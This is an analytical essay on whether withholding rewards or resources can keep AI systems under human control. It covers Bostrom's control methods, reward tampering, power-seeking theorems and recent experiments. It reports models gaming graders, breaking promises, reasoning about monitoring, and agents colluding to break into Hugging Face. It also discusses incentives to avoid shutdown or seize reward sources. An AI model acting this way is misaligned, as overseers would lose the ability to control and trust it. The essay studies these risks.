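# Denying AI systems rewards or resources as a means of keeping humans in control

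## What denying rewards or resources to an AI would mean

One proposal for keeping humans in control of AI is to withhold rewards or resources that an AI system might want or need. Depending on the version, people would hold back its reward, ration its computing power and money, restrict its access to other systems, or refuse to let it own property. "Denial" here means any of these measures.

The idea comes from ordinary working life, where whoever controls the pay and supplies has a good deal of control over the worker, even without watching the work. Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal–agent problem. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher illustrates it with a buyer who hires somebody to view houses. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the hired person viewed, and the hired person wants the fee but will never have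 to live in the house. Shareholders have a similar problem with company managers, and a classic remedy is to pay the managers in company stock.

Pay works in these cases because the worker already wants money and cannot simply take it. Both conditions need checking for an AI system, and it is not obvious what its "pay" would be.

### An agent with a budget

An AI system might manage the servers that a company rents by the hour from a cloud provider. It would rent more servers when traffic to the company's website rises, release them when traffic falls, and pay for them from a monthly budget of, say, $40,000. A manager would set the budget and could stop the system at any time.

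This system is an agent, meaning software that chooses actions over several steps to bring about a result. (In the principal–agent problem, "agent" refers to a human employee.) The company is the system's operator: it runs the system and decides what it may use. The manager acts for the company.

Reward is the term most likely to mislead. In machine learning, reward is a number that a training process assigns to behaviour and uses to adjust the system. The developers of the server agent might have given it high numbers for fast pages and low ones for idle machines. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on the law of AI agents, compares this kind of training to reprimanding a puppy that urinates indoors. The owner hopes the puppy learns not to urinate anywhere in the house, but it may learn only to avoid the living room. Reward is the closest thing an AI has to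 a wage, but the resemblance is weak because the system does not accumulate the numbers or spend them, and there may be no reward signal at all once the agent is at work for the company.

An incentive is, more broadly, any reason a system has to act because the action would help it score well or reach its goal. A system can have incentives without having feelings. Arbel and colleagues point out that even *E. coli* bacteria change course as the nutrients and toxins around them change, and that a software agent stuck on slow hardware will move its processing to the cloud. They infer that such agents will also respond to penalties and permissions. That seems plausible as a general tendency, though adapting to a slow machine is much simpler than predicting what a manager will do next month and acting accordingly.

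The comparison with supplies holds up better than the one with pay. A resource is anything that can be used for many purposes, such as computing power ("compute"), money, data, access rights or legal title. The server agent's resources are its budget, the rented machines, its passwords, and the provider account held in the company's name. Arbel and colleagues write, "An AI with no compute cannot even run." *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls electricity the food of machines and draws a parallel with prisons, which restrict a person's access to energy and information. By that analogy, punishing an AI by degrees would mean reducing its supply of electricity or compute. The same work says that all this depends on humans keeping control of the power outlets.

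An agent may want resources as a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, or as an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps with something else. Suppose the server agent's final goal is to keep the website fast. It then has no final goal of being rich or staying switched on, but spare machines and continued operation would both help it keep the site fast. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalises this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same instrumental goals useful, among them survival and resources. If the thesis is right, an operator who controls resources can influence almost any agent, whatever its final goal, but almost any agent also has a reason to take that control away from the operator.

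Human control is the ability of people to correct, redirect or stop an AI system, and to have that decision take effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that intervention in practice requires enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping the activity. It adds that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down and still lack an acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. For example, if nobody at a company remembers how to run the servers by hand, the manager will not press the stop button, even though it works. The paper also says that control need not mean approving every action, and that bounded permissions and tested procedures can provide some of it. A monthly budget is one such bounded permission.

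### Where denial falls in Bostrom's division

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of controlling an AI much more intelligent than people into two kinds. Motivation selection shapes what the AI wants, and capability control limits what it can do. Capability control is appealing because its limits are supposed to hold whatever the AI's motivations are, as *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a later post in Danaher's series, explains. They should therefore hold even for a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers or operators intended.

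Bostrom put four methods under capability control:

- Boxing restricts the channels between the AI and the world. Physical boxing leaves it only a few devices through which to act. Informational boxing narrows what flows in and out, in the extreme case to a text terminal on which the AI may answer only yes or no.
- Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. One of Bostrom's versions has the AI work for a stream of cryptographic reward tokens.
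- Stunting hampers the AI itself, with slow hardware, less memory or a narrow diet of data.
- Tripwires monitor the AI's behaviour, its abilities or its internal processing, and lead to a shutdown if it crosses a line.

Denial overlaps with all four methods on this list rather than being a fifth. Giving the server agent fewer machines is stunting, and keeping the payroll passwords from it is boxing. Promising it a larger budget next month for good conduct is an incentive method. A tripwire only detects trouble, but the shutdown that follows denies the agent everything at once.

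Cutting an AI agent's budget makes it less able to act, whatever its goals. *Threatening* to cut the budget gives the agent an incentive to cooperate, but only if it has a use for the money, expects the manager to carry out the threat, and sees no better way to keep the money. Discussions of denial often shift between the two. In his IEET article, Danaher says he finds Bostrom's incentive category confusing because it seems to overlap with motivation selection. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives what is probably the clearest explanation: incentive methods leave the agent's goal unchanged but change the world so that different actions achieve it.

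Bostrom described the weakness of that approach two years before the book. He wrote that people might arrange things so that an agent best achieves its goal by promoting human welfare, but if circumstances later changed and another way worked better, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". He was writing about agents that might become superintelligent, which the server agent is not. The same reasoning still applies, because an agent that behaves well only to get resources from an operator will do so only as long as the operator is the best source of them.

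### Four forms of the proposal

There are at least four different plans for denying AI systems rewards or resources, and each depends on different factual assumptions.

Withholding reward is the form of denial closest to docking someone's pay. Developers routinely do it in training by giving harmful answers a negative score. It can help control a system already at work only if the system is still learning from the reward or came out of training pursuing it. The operator must also control the channel through which the reward arrives and be able to tell good results from bad ones. According to the IEET article, Bostrom was doubtful about this last condition, and he also worried that an AI might come to distrust the people who hand out the reward and take precautions against them. If training left the server agent pursuing a fast website rather than a high score for one, withholding the score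 takes away nothing it pursues.

Limiting resources means capping the agent's compute, money, data or access. This requires no theory about what the agent finds rewarding, but it assumes that the agent cannot get the same things elsewhere. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) examines the opposite assumption through the well-known story of an AI whose sole goal is to make paperclips and which consumes the world's resources in doing so. The story assumes that the AI develops some means of appropriating resources. In the paper's model, building power uses up resources, and an agent can take whatever weaker agents hold. An AI with very little must therefore begin with somebody so weak that it can take from them without using up any of its own resources. Philosophers usually explain how the AI gets started by supposing that it persuades people or trades services with them.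 A spending cap alone prevents neither, so the server agent's $40,000 is a real limit only if the agent cannot talk a sales representative into free credits or take in paid work on the company's machines at night.

If AI systems cannot legally own anything, the law denies them resources, rather than the operator. An agent can still spend its company's money, but it owns nothing it handles, and the company can close the account. This approach assumes that banks, cloud providers and courts will ask who the owner is, and that the agent cannot get the same result by having a willing human hold property on its behalf. Arbel and colleagues propose something close to the reverse, an "algorithmic corporation" that humans own and AIs run, and that can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. They argue that a fine deters only a party with something to lose, so courts cannot use fines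 to deter AI systems that own nothing. If paying damages would drain the compute that an AI manager needs for its goals, the manager has a reason to take precautions. Supporters of refusing ownership can answer that assets make an AI more powerful, and much of the disagreement is about which effect is larger.

Designing the agent so that it has no incentive to resist is the odd one out, because it withholds nothing. It belongs with the others because they all give the agent something to resist. In Bostrom's terms it falls under motivation selection. Researchers analyse such designs with causal influence diagrams, graphs of decisions, events and utilities that show what an agent has an incentive to influence. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives a simple criterion: an agent can have an instrumental incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a directed path from the agent's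 decision to its utility, or at the end of one. For the server agent, one such path runs as follows:

traffic forecast → manager's budget decision → number of machines → speed of the website

The agent's score depends partly on the manager's budget decision, so the agent may have an incentive to steer that decision, for instance by forecasting more traffic than it expects. A designer could try to remove this incentive by scoring the agent only on how well it uses whatever budget it gets. This assumes that designers can choose what the agent actually pursues. Arbel and colleagues are pessimistic about this for current systems. They describe these systems' goals as generalisations from training data, several kinds of reward, the operator's instructions, the user's request and the environment, some of which conflict.

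### Four tests

The plans differ so much that a single verdict on "denial" would not mean much. It is more useful to ask the same four questions about each version: does denial affect what the system does, can anyone enforce it, is the system still worth running, and will operators continue the denial? If the answer to any of these is no, that version does not keep people in control for long.

Whether denial affects what the system does depends on whether it serves as a cap or a threat. A cap has to limit the abilities that matter. Halving the server agent's budget slows the website but does little to prevent a well-placed deletion, which takes almost no resources. A threat has to matter to the agent's goal, and it has to lead the agent to comply rather than hide whatever would provoke the cut, since expecting a cut gives it a reason to do either.

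How well a limit can be enforced depends partly on where it is implemented. The server agent administers the machines on which a software limit would run. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that access controls in general are built on the assumption that an accountable human started every process, and that an agent with deep access to its host computer may subvert them. It proposes building an adjustable performance limit into the chip. The agent would find that harder to tamper with, though somebody would still have to decide when to adjust it.

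Stunting an AI can also make it less useful. According to Bostrom in the IEET article, an AI that is stunted too little can overcome its handicaps, while one that is stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software. The range between these extremes, if there is one, probably varies by task. For example, denying a server agent the authority to rent servers makes it safe but leaves the company with no reason to run it.

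Even if a limit works and leaves the system useful, the people in charge may loosen or remove it. Bostrom expected developers to grow impatient with tripwires that kept interrupting their projects. *Superintelligence 13* raises a related objection that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay the problem, and that an AI under such limits may lose out to an unconstrained one as soon as somebody else is less careful. It replies that a constrained AI might be almost as useful as a free one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. A political scientist in the same discussion complains that the other participants keep writing "we" as though a single careful party ran every AI, when rival states and agencies will run them with different values and partial information. The manager of the server agent faces similar pressure on a smaller scale. Each month that the website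 is slow and a competitor's is fast gives the manager a reason to raise the budget, and the manager can do that without ever deciding to give up control.

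## Withholding the reward signal

Most AI systems in use today finished training before their operators received them, so they no longer learn from reward. People disagree about whether training left many of them wanting reward.

### How reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. For a language model, one round goes roughly as follows:

1. The model gets a task, such as a programming problem, and writes several answers. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly by chance, with probabilities that depend on its weights, the billions of numbers inside it.
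2. A grader scores each answer. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or a person.
3. The training algorithm changes the weights slightly, so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less so.
4. The process starts again with another task.

The score is the reward, and it goes to the training algorithm. The model does not normally get to read it.

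When training ends, the developers usually freeze the weights. The server agent from the previous section would then go on renting and releasing machines, but it would no longer receive a reward when the website was fast, so the manager would have no reward to withhold. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts agents like this, which only act once training has ended, with human beings, who act and learn from feedback at the same time.

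There are two partial exceptions. Developers can use records of the agent's work to train its next version, but then the reward arrives late and changes the successor. An operator can also write feedback into the text that the model reads as it works. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes how models with fixed weights can still adapt to such feedback, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. For example, the manager could have the server agent read "last hour's score: 3 out of 10". But this message doesn't change the agent's weights, and its effect depends on how earlier training shaped the agent.

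Even during training, the size of a reward means nothing by itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, makes this easy to see. The algorithm takes a group of answers to the same task and works out an "advantage" for each one:

advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

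A positive advantage makes an answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four answers get 1, every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. The same happens if all four get 0. (Programmers add a tiny number to the denominator so that the computer never divides zero by zero.)

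Rewards of 101 and 100 would produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Halving every reward would also leave the advantages unchanged, because the method divides by the standard deviation, which would halve too. In some related methods that skip this division, scaling down every reward would slow learning. Even in those methods, adding a constant to every answer's reward makes no difference on average, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one and so cannot all rise together.

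Lowering the reward for every answer by the same amount does not correct a model's behavior. Giving bad answers a lower reward than good ones does change its behavior, but that is ordinary training.

### Paying by the step

The constant cancels only if every attempt gets the same amount of it. An agent that works in steps can often affect how many steps it takes, in which case a bonus for each step favours longer attempts.

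Suppose an agent can either finish its task in one step for a reward of 5, or carry on for ten steps with a reward of 0.4 each, for a total of 4. Finishing gives the higher reward. If the developer then adds 0.2 to the reward for every step, finishing gives 5.2 and carrying on gives 6, so the agent now gets more reward by carrying on.

| Added to each step | Finish at once | Take ten further steps |
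|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.8 | 2 |
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| +0.2 | 5.2 | 6 |

With a bonus of *b* per step, the totals become 5 + *b* and 4 + 10*b*, so the second is larger once *b* exceeds one ninth, or about 0.11. The developer may not have intended this effect. Designers of walking robots, for example, often give a small reward for each moment that the robot stays upright.

Rewarding an agent for each step can give it an incentive to keep running. If a shutdown would end those rewards, training will favour any behaviour the agent happens on that makes a shutdown less likely. This incentive comes from the reward function the developer chose, so it would exist even if the instrumental convergence thesis were false. This is also one of the few cases where lowering reward across the board is useful, because subtracting 0.2 from the reward at each step makes finishing more attractive.

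### Whether trained systems want reward

An agent trained with reward does not necessarily pursue reward. The best-known argument for this comes from the AI researcher Alex Turner. His *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever processes inside the network came before it, and that nothing in this mechanism makes the network pursue reward itself. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A server agent of this kind would prefer a perfect score with the website down to a fast website with no score. Turner expected training to produce agents that pursue other things, such as the fast website or something that tended to go along with it.

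He later added a note limiting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust behaviour directly from scores without having the agent plan using a model of the world. GRPO is one of these methods.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about an idealised agent that forms hypotheses about its goal and plans accordingly. If people send the agent a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them, and leave it to work out what, it may suppose that the state of the world satisfied them, but it may also suppose that the sending of the reward did. Both hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed, and no later observation can refute the second. An agent that takes the second hypothesis seriously has an incentive to intervene in how its reward arrives.

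*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that suspects its reward is whatever number somebody types at a certain keyboard in Oxford. The agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard once to test this suspicion. Keeping the keyboard could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. As a remedy, the paper proposes an agent that values each plan by the most pessimistic world-model it finds credible. If one credible model implies that seizing the keyboard earns little reward because it would not satisfy the operators, the pessimistic agent leaves the keyboard alone.

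In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival.

Turner and Cohen disagree less than their titles suggest, because Turner was writing about the networks that one family of algorithms produces and Cohen about a planner whose goal is whatever its reward indicates. Cohen and colleagues also say that their argument needs a few assumptions. The main question is whether training a capable network would turn it into something like that planner. It need not, since a network can score well without having any hypothesis about where the scores come from. But language models have usually read a great deal about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning starts. A thought such as "what will the grader check?" can therefore arise by chance, and if it leads to better scores,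 training will strengthen it by the mechanism Turner described.

### What recent models do

Reward hacking, or scoring well by a route the designers did not intend, is common in current models, but it does not settle the dispute. A model that writes the expected test results into its code may only have learned a trick that worked. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) mentions a robotic gripper that learned to position itself between the camera and an object, so that the object looked grasped. The gripper needed no concept of reward to learn this. The paper reserves "wireheading" for cases in which an agent interferes with how its reward is computed or observed, which many researchers call reward tampering.

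To get closer to the motive, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour followed, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They further trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents, such as invented memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other's, the two were reversed.

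Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. A model that followed its developers' wishes would break the promise less often when it believed that the leadership wanted honesty, while a model that followed the grader would break it more often. The documents had to give the leadership and the grader opposing preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that everyone else likes it too.

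The researchers ran this on checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training stage that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task done and 24% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

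Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence on these choices rose clearly on some tests, but the evidence was mixed on two others. They also tested a separate model, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that outside researchers had trained to reward-hack. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The same kind of training raised Kimi K2.5's average shift only from 2 to 15 points.

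This is probably the best evidence so far against a strong reading of Turner's view, though it concerns checkpoints that OpenAI never released. It also bears on denial, which the experiment was not designed to test. During the coding task, nobody rewarded the late checkpoint for keeping its promise or withheld reward for breaking it, yet a belief about the grader was enough to bring promise-breaking down to 9%. An operator might therefore get good behaviour from such a model with little effort, but only while the model believes that somebody is grading it and that the grader wants what the operator wants.

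Models sometimes write this kind of thinking down. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, found that explicit reasoning about graders, rewards and monitoring increased during the same stage of o3's training. In one test, it increased while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. It was rare in ordinary use. In samples of recent traffic, manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT turns.

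Later training does not reliably remove such reasoning. On an impossible coding task, the share of o3's answers containing it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the end of the capabilities stage and release. On a test about falsifying records, the share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the falsifying nearly stopped. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had come to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write its reasoning down.

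In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, researchers gave models an instruction and a hint that disobeying it would be rewarded. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. Warning it that humans would review its reasoning whenever it exploited the hint had a limited effect. It still followed the hint some of the time, in some cases after reasoning that the warning was a bluff.

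The ultimate goal of such a model is still unclear. A commenter on the post argued that because the model cheated openly, its only goal was reward on the current task, since a system with longer-term plans would avoid giving itself away. One of the researchers wrote that the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is". The answer matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to control a model through reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek a grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. In the second case, it has no reason to keep satisfying graders that can no longer affect that goal.

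### Bostrom's reward tokens

Even if a system does want reward for its own sake, the operator may not be able to withhold it. An ordinary reward is only a number, and an agent that could write to the right place in a computer's memory could set that number to any value it liked.

Bostrom's cryptographic reward tokens are meant to make reward scarce. According to the IEET article, each token is a sequence of numbers that works as the key to a cipher. People create the tokens before building the AI, store them securely, and destroy them if the AI ever tries to take them. The AI's highest goal is to obtain these tokens, which are nearly meaningless to people.

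Bostrom added two conditions. First, the AI's utility has an upper bound, and the next token is worth 99% of that maximum, the one after it 99% of what remains, and so on, so all later tokens together are worth only 1% of the maximum. Second, the AI must believe that its risk of losing the next token is at least 2% if it defects and below 1% if it cooperates.

Cooperating then brings more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the next token alone, and defecting brings at most 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702. A successful plot to secure every later token could add at most 0.01, and a cooperating AI can expect to get most of that anyway. *Superintelligence 13* says the steep discounting is meant to make long-term plans not worth the short-term risk of detection.

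The arithmetic works only if the AI wants the tokens as its final goal, values them on a bounded scale, cares overwhelmingly about the next one, and holds the right beliefs about the risks. Training would have to produce all of this, so the scheme depends on motivation selection even though Bostrom listed it under capability control. A developer who could install a goal that exactly might reasonably prefer to install a better one. "Collect these keys" is much easier to specify than "do what is good for people", but the experiments above suggest that developers do not yet know how to specify either goal through reward; they cannot even tell what o3's late checkpoint was pursuing.

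The AI would also have to trust the people who hold the tokens. According to IEET, Bostrom thought it might worry that they would become incapacitated or be replaced in a "regime change". He also said the AI might wonder whether it was in a simulation, in which case its estimates of the risks could be very different from 1% and 2%.

### Taking over the source

If humans control an agent by withholding reward, the agent has a reason to seize control of the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the reward function is usually a computer program, so an agent that seeks to maximise reward may have an incentive to change that program or its output. Encrypting the reward blocks this route, but the agent could still target the place where the reward is stored or the people with access to it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes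 cases where a human is part of the reward process as especially concerning, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

Withholding rewards strengthens the agent's incentive to seize the supply. An agent that receives 99 of every 100 tokens on time would gain only one more per hundred by seizing the supply, while an agent whose operator regularly withholds half of them would double what it receives. An operator who wants to avoid this has to deliver tokens reliably and use withholding mainly as a threat, which means that the agent must believe in a punishment it rarely or never sees.

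Capping the total reward an agent can collect seems like a natural way to reduce the temptation, and Bostrom's bounded utility relies on a similar idea. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a capped reward on simple agents in two tasks.

The reward signal worked like hunger. It rewarded the agents for relieving a need, up to a fixed total, and they could relieve the need themselves. They ended their attempts with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it was the better policy at every setting the researchers checked. The agents did worse with this signal than without it. Adding a modest penalty for relieving the need got them to do the task again.

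These agents were far simpler than the systems Bostrom had in mind, and they did not maximise reward, since they passed up the better policy. They learned the easy source of reward and stayed with it, which fits Turner's account of training rather well. The useful result for an operator is that the cap did not protect the task, but penalising the shortcut did.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with each other, although OpenAI meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these took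 part in the attack. The agents seemed to attack primarily to understand how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, and much less to steal answers.

The benchmark's designers had unintentionally left many of the agents with impossible tasks, which in effect withheld a passing score from them. The agents looked for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. They went to considerable lengths to get around a check they believed it would make, though OpenAI had not implemented that check.

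This test used finished models, so the score may not have been a reward in the training sense. That gives more reason to doubt that the problem ends when training does. Højmark and colleagues report that METR had evaluated one of the tested models, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same set-up.

METR based its conclusions about motive on six days at OpenAI's offices, a period that OpenAI defined, and on an analysis that relied heavily on AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. The investigators could not question the main model involved, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

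Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others cheat. This finding does not fit the picture of an agent working for its own score. Agents also joined the attack despite recognising that it was unethical and outside their assignment, because they thought the research would be broadly useful and were inclined to help their "peers". The volunteers had already agreed to risk the failing score that an operator might threaten them with.

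## Why an AI may want resources that nobody rewards it for

An agent can come to want money or machines for what it can do with them, just as most people who want money want it for what it buys. This can happen even if a developer, worried about greedy agents, never rewards the agent for acquiring anything.

Suppose the developers of the server agent reward it only for the website's speed, not for having machines. During training, the site still runs faster whenever the agent has spare machines ready, so training favours renting them early. If training also gives the agent the goal of a fast website, it can work out that an account with a second cloud provider would help, even if it never had one in training.

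The developers could also subtract points for each machine the agent holds. That would give the agent a reason to hold fewer machines, but the penalty is unlikely to cover other resources, such as free credits, spare passwords or a favour owed by a sales representative.

### Omohundro and Bostrom

Stephen Omohundro argued in two 2008 papers that all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom developed the same underlying idea four years later but had doubts about the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. He pointed out that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but they do it because failing to would interfere with many of their other goals.

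Bostrom's argument about survival applies to any agent whose final goal extends into the future. Because software can copy itself, he thought an agent might care less about preserving one particular program than about making sure that something keeps pursuing its goal. An agent with more money or compute can still do whatever it already planned to do, and can use the extra to do it better.

Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is false, very capable agents might all settle on modest goals that need few resources.

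Neither thesis is very precise. Bostrom wrote that some instrumental goals help with "a wide range" of final goals, which leaves open how wide the range is and how to measure it.

### Counting goals

Alex Turner, who later argued that trained systems need not pursue reward, tried to make this idea precise. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about agents in simplified worlds. A small example shows how it works.

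An agent has two buttons. The left button shuts it down permanently. The right button lets it into a hall with three doors, A, B and C, and it stays permanently behind whichever one it chooses. Suppose the agent gives each of these four outcomes a different value and cares only about where it ends up.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank the four end states, and each state comes top in six of them. The agent therefore presses the left button under six rankings and the right button under the other eighteen, or three quarters of them. It presses the right button only to reach the end state it wants, since none of the rankings gives any value to the button or the hall.

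With only one door in the hall, there are two end states and two rankings, and the share falls to a half.

| Doors in the hall | Rankings of the end states | Share in which the right button is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 24 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 9/10 |

Denying resources by locking two of the three doors seems to help, because it reduces the share of rankings that give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, but that share never falls below half while one door stays open. The operator also has to consider whether the agent can force the locks. If B and C are locked, one of them is still the best end state in 12 of the 24 rankings. In those rankings the agent has a reason to break the locks, assuming that doing so has no downside for the agent.

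Turner and colleagues also gave a definition of power. The power of a position is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many different goals:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in position s, and V\*(s) is the total reward that an agent would collect from s onwards if it acted optimally. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the value of each end state is a random number between 0 and 1, with all numbers equally likely, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The hall with three doors has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

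An action that leads to more power is not always better for most goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a small world where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the action that leads to more power is optimal with a probability of only one third. Similarly, if a side entrance led straight to A and B, while the hall was a slower route to A, B and C, only an agent that liked C best would use the hall.

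### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, which are worlds with a finite number of states in which the agent's next state depends only on its present state and its action. The theorem assumes that the agent always knows its state and acts optimally. The result about shutdown also requires the agent to care about its average reward over the very long run. An agent that cared only about the next moment would compare shutdown with the hall and would have no general tendency to prefer either.

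Turner and colleagues use "most" in a special sense. They take a reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards, and count each shuffled version once. The three quarters in the example is a share of those versions, not the probability that a developer will build an agent that avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

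Turner and colleagues' theorem covers keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They only conjecture that optimal agents who care about the distant future would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, though people sometimes suppose they proved this too.

No real system acts optimally, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced the assumption of optimality with "retargetability". The paper considers decision-making processes with an adjustable setting, which could be the agent's values or the reward function that developers use in training. A process is retargetable away from shutdown if, whenever a setting leads to shutdown, swapping the values within that setting can make the process do something else. If every setting that leads to shutdown has *n* such swaps, and all the resulting settings are different, then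 at least *n* times as many settings lead away from shutdown as towards it. In the example with three doors, the agent's top value can move from shutdown to A, B or C, so *n* is 3.

Many crude decision-makers are retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli use the example of the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die to a ghost or go on to eat a cherry or an apple. A player is retargetable if it chooses among the three at random, or if it reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only when the number is 1. A player that always runs into the ghost, whatever its setting, is not retargetable.

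The extension matters for denial because it does not depend on whether trained systems want reward, which is disputed. If changing the reward function changes what the trained network pursues, the counting argument applies even to a network that has no interest in reward. Turner and Tadepalli describe this effect of reward functions on trained agents' goals as speculation.

Turner and Tadepalli also expect better training methods to be more retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older method called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can make it pursue anything outside. A method that explores well can learn to fetch whichever item the developer rewards. Operators want agents they can direct at many different tasks, which is roughly the property that makes the theorem apply. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli attributed the harmlessness of existing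 agents to their inability to learn long sequences of actions, an explanation that would not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face this July.

### Useful things that agents leave alone

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

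- Goal realisation: some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he writes that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that AI systems will care so little about such things that they would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve their goals.

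In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow draws a similar distinction using trade-offs rather than scruples. Being a billionaire might well help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the time it would take is worth more to him than the money. If an AI's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to collect resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

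Suppose the server agent has a 90% chance of keeping the website fast this month with the machines it has, and a 95% chance if it opens a second account against the manager's orders and goes undetected. If the manager finds the account, the manager shuts the agent down and it fails. Opening the account then makes sense only if the chance of discovery is below about 5%, because 0.95 × 0.95 is roughly 0.90. A tighter budget would raise that threshold. So the extra machines would be useful to the agent, but not worth pursuing if the manager is even moderately attentive.

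Some people reply that such costs would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs small assumes something about what the agent wants. This seems only partly right, because the chance of discovery depends partly on how well the agent can hide the account, and that improves with ability, whatever the agent wants.

### Objections to the counting

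Thorstad also objects to the theorem itself. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent may want that ability in order to save the whales. If it avoids shutdown for that reason, it may cause problems for its operator, but it does not follow that it will try to disempower anybody.

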